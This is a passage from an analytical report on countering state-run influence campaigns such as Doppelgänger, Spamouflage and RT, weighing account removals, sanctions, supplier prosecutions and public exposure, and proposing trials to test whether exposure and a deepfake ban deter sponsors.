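Colley reviewed English-language research on influence campaigns since 2016 and found good evidence for fact-checking and for teaching people to recognise manipulation, but much less on measures against the people who run the campaigns. Doppelgänger and Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, both continued at scale after platforms removed large numbers of accounts. Colley concludes that removals cause "slowdowns rather than shutdowns".

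The EU's ban on the Russian broadcaster RT in March 2022 had a clearer effect. Visits from search engines stopped at once, visits from social media fell by 70 per cent, and the site's worldwide traffic fell by 18 per cent. RT later recovered some of its reach through copies of its site and other people's YouTube channels, but this took time and money. In 2024 American prosecutors alleged that RT had secretly paid the US company Tenet Media $10 million to produce videos. Tenet closed and lost a YouTube channel with 316,000 subscribers, but RT kept operating.

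Nobody can say whether such measures deter, because governments rarely explain why they stopped doing something and a campaign that never happened leaves no trace. Researchers also tend to study what they can count, such as deleted posts, and those counts can mislead. Colley compares this with the Vietnam War, in which American commanders took counts of enemy dead as a sign that they were winning.

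### Going after the suppliers

The EU has begun to rely less on exposure. The focus of yearly reports by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, shifted from how to analyse campaigns in 2023 to how to deter them in 2026 (EEAS, *Dismantling the Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) house of cards* (2026)). The 2026 report says that "exposure alone does not stop operations", though it adds to their costs. It treats a campaign as a supply chain that runs from funding and staff through web addresses and accounts to publication, and discusses where sanctions, police or regulators can break it.

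Prosecuting suppliers can avoid the hardest part of attribution. A prosecutor who charges a dealer in fake accounts with fraud does not have to prove which government was a customer. In 2025 European police arrested seven people and dismantled a network behind 49 million fake accounts. Most customers of such services are probably ordinary criminals, but state contractors buy fake accounts too. Sanctions, however, require investigators to identify a person or organisation. The EU has listed about 150 people and organisations for manipulating information under its Ukraine sanctions, and more than 60 others under separate rules for Belarus and for Russian destabilisation.

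Raising the running cost of a cheap campaign may achieve little. Suppose the campaign worth 10 in the earlier example brings in 11 and costs 1 to run. Tripling the running cost reduces the gain only to 8, which still exceeds the expected cost of exposure, 5.7. If benefits are proportional to audience size, halving the audience reduces the gain to 4.5, and exposure then deters the campaign. On these numbers, governments would do better to shrink a campaign's audience than to raise its running cost.

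An agency that runs its own AI model and creates its own accounts also has few suppliers that others could target. The measures carry risks too. Russia retaliated against Western news outlets when Western countries restricted RT. Colley warns that illiberal governments could use powers over online content to silence critics.

Disruption does not require a treaty, but a treaty could help. Members could promise to close suppliers on their territory that serve foreign campaigns, as German and Estonian services did for Doppelgänger. That promise would be easier to check than one about intelligence agencies, since investigators could report a company by name and see whether it was still operating a month later.

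### What exposure does for the targets

Even if a state never stops, it may reach fewer people. Most engagement with a post happens in the first few hours, so quick removal matters. Alethea found that only about 38,000 of Doppelgänger's roughly 150,000 reposts were still visible by 10 October 2026, because X had suspended many of the accounts.

Fact-checks can help voters even if nobody names the sponsor. They reduce belief in false claims on average, although they will not reach everyone who saw the fake.

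Exposure also affects people other than the sponsor. A video producer or web host may refuse the next contract once a court case shows who was paying. FireEye thought the 2013 reports on Chinese hacking probably gave the US government the political support it needed to confront Beijing, so exposure may have made the later indictments easier.

Exposure can also do harm. Colley argues that journalists and politicians gave Doppelgänger and Spamouflage more attention than their small audiences deserved. In Taiwan, the opposition accuses the government of acting against Chinese influence while ignoring American influence. Governments could limit these problems by publishing evidence only when a campaign has already reached many people, and otherwise passing it quietly to the platforms.

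### Testing exposure and testing a ban

Researchers could run a trial to test whether exposure makes operators less likely to return. Platforms often find networks of false accounts that few people have seen. They could remove all of these networks, immediately publish reports on a randomly chosen half, and hold back the other reports for six months. Investigators would then use login and payment records to see which operators returned. If 60 per cent returned in the unpublished group and 40 per cent in the published group, about 100 networks in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. The trial would cover only minor networks, because it would be wrong to hold back a report on a campaign that was reaching many voters. A sponsor with networks in both groups might also learn from the published reports and change its behaviour in both, which could hide the effect of exposure.

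Testing a ban requires preparation before anyone signs it. Governments made the 2015 agreement without arranging a shared public count of intrusions, so outside observers relied on one company's figures. Before a deepfake agreement, investigators in several countries could agree on how to count fakes traced to states and publish figures for the previous two years. They would count fakes aimed at future members separately from those aimed at similar nonmembers. If the yearly number aimed at members then fell from 40 to 10 while the number aimed at nonmembers stayed near 40, the agreement would be the likely cause. If both fell, the states behind the fakes might have changed their policies for other reasons or become better at hiding their involvement.

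The members could also delay the penalties until a year after the promise took effect. If the number fell in the first year, that would suggest the promise itself had some influence, although some governments might hold back early because they expected the penalties. If the number fell only once the penalties began, negotiators of the next ban would know to settle the penalties first.
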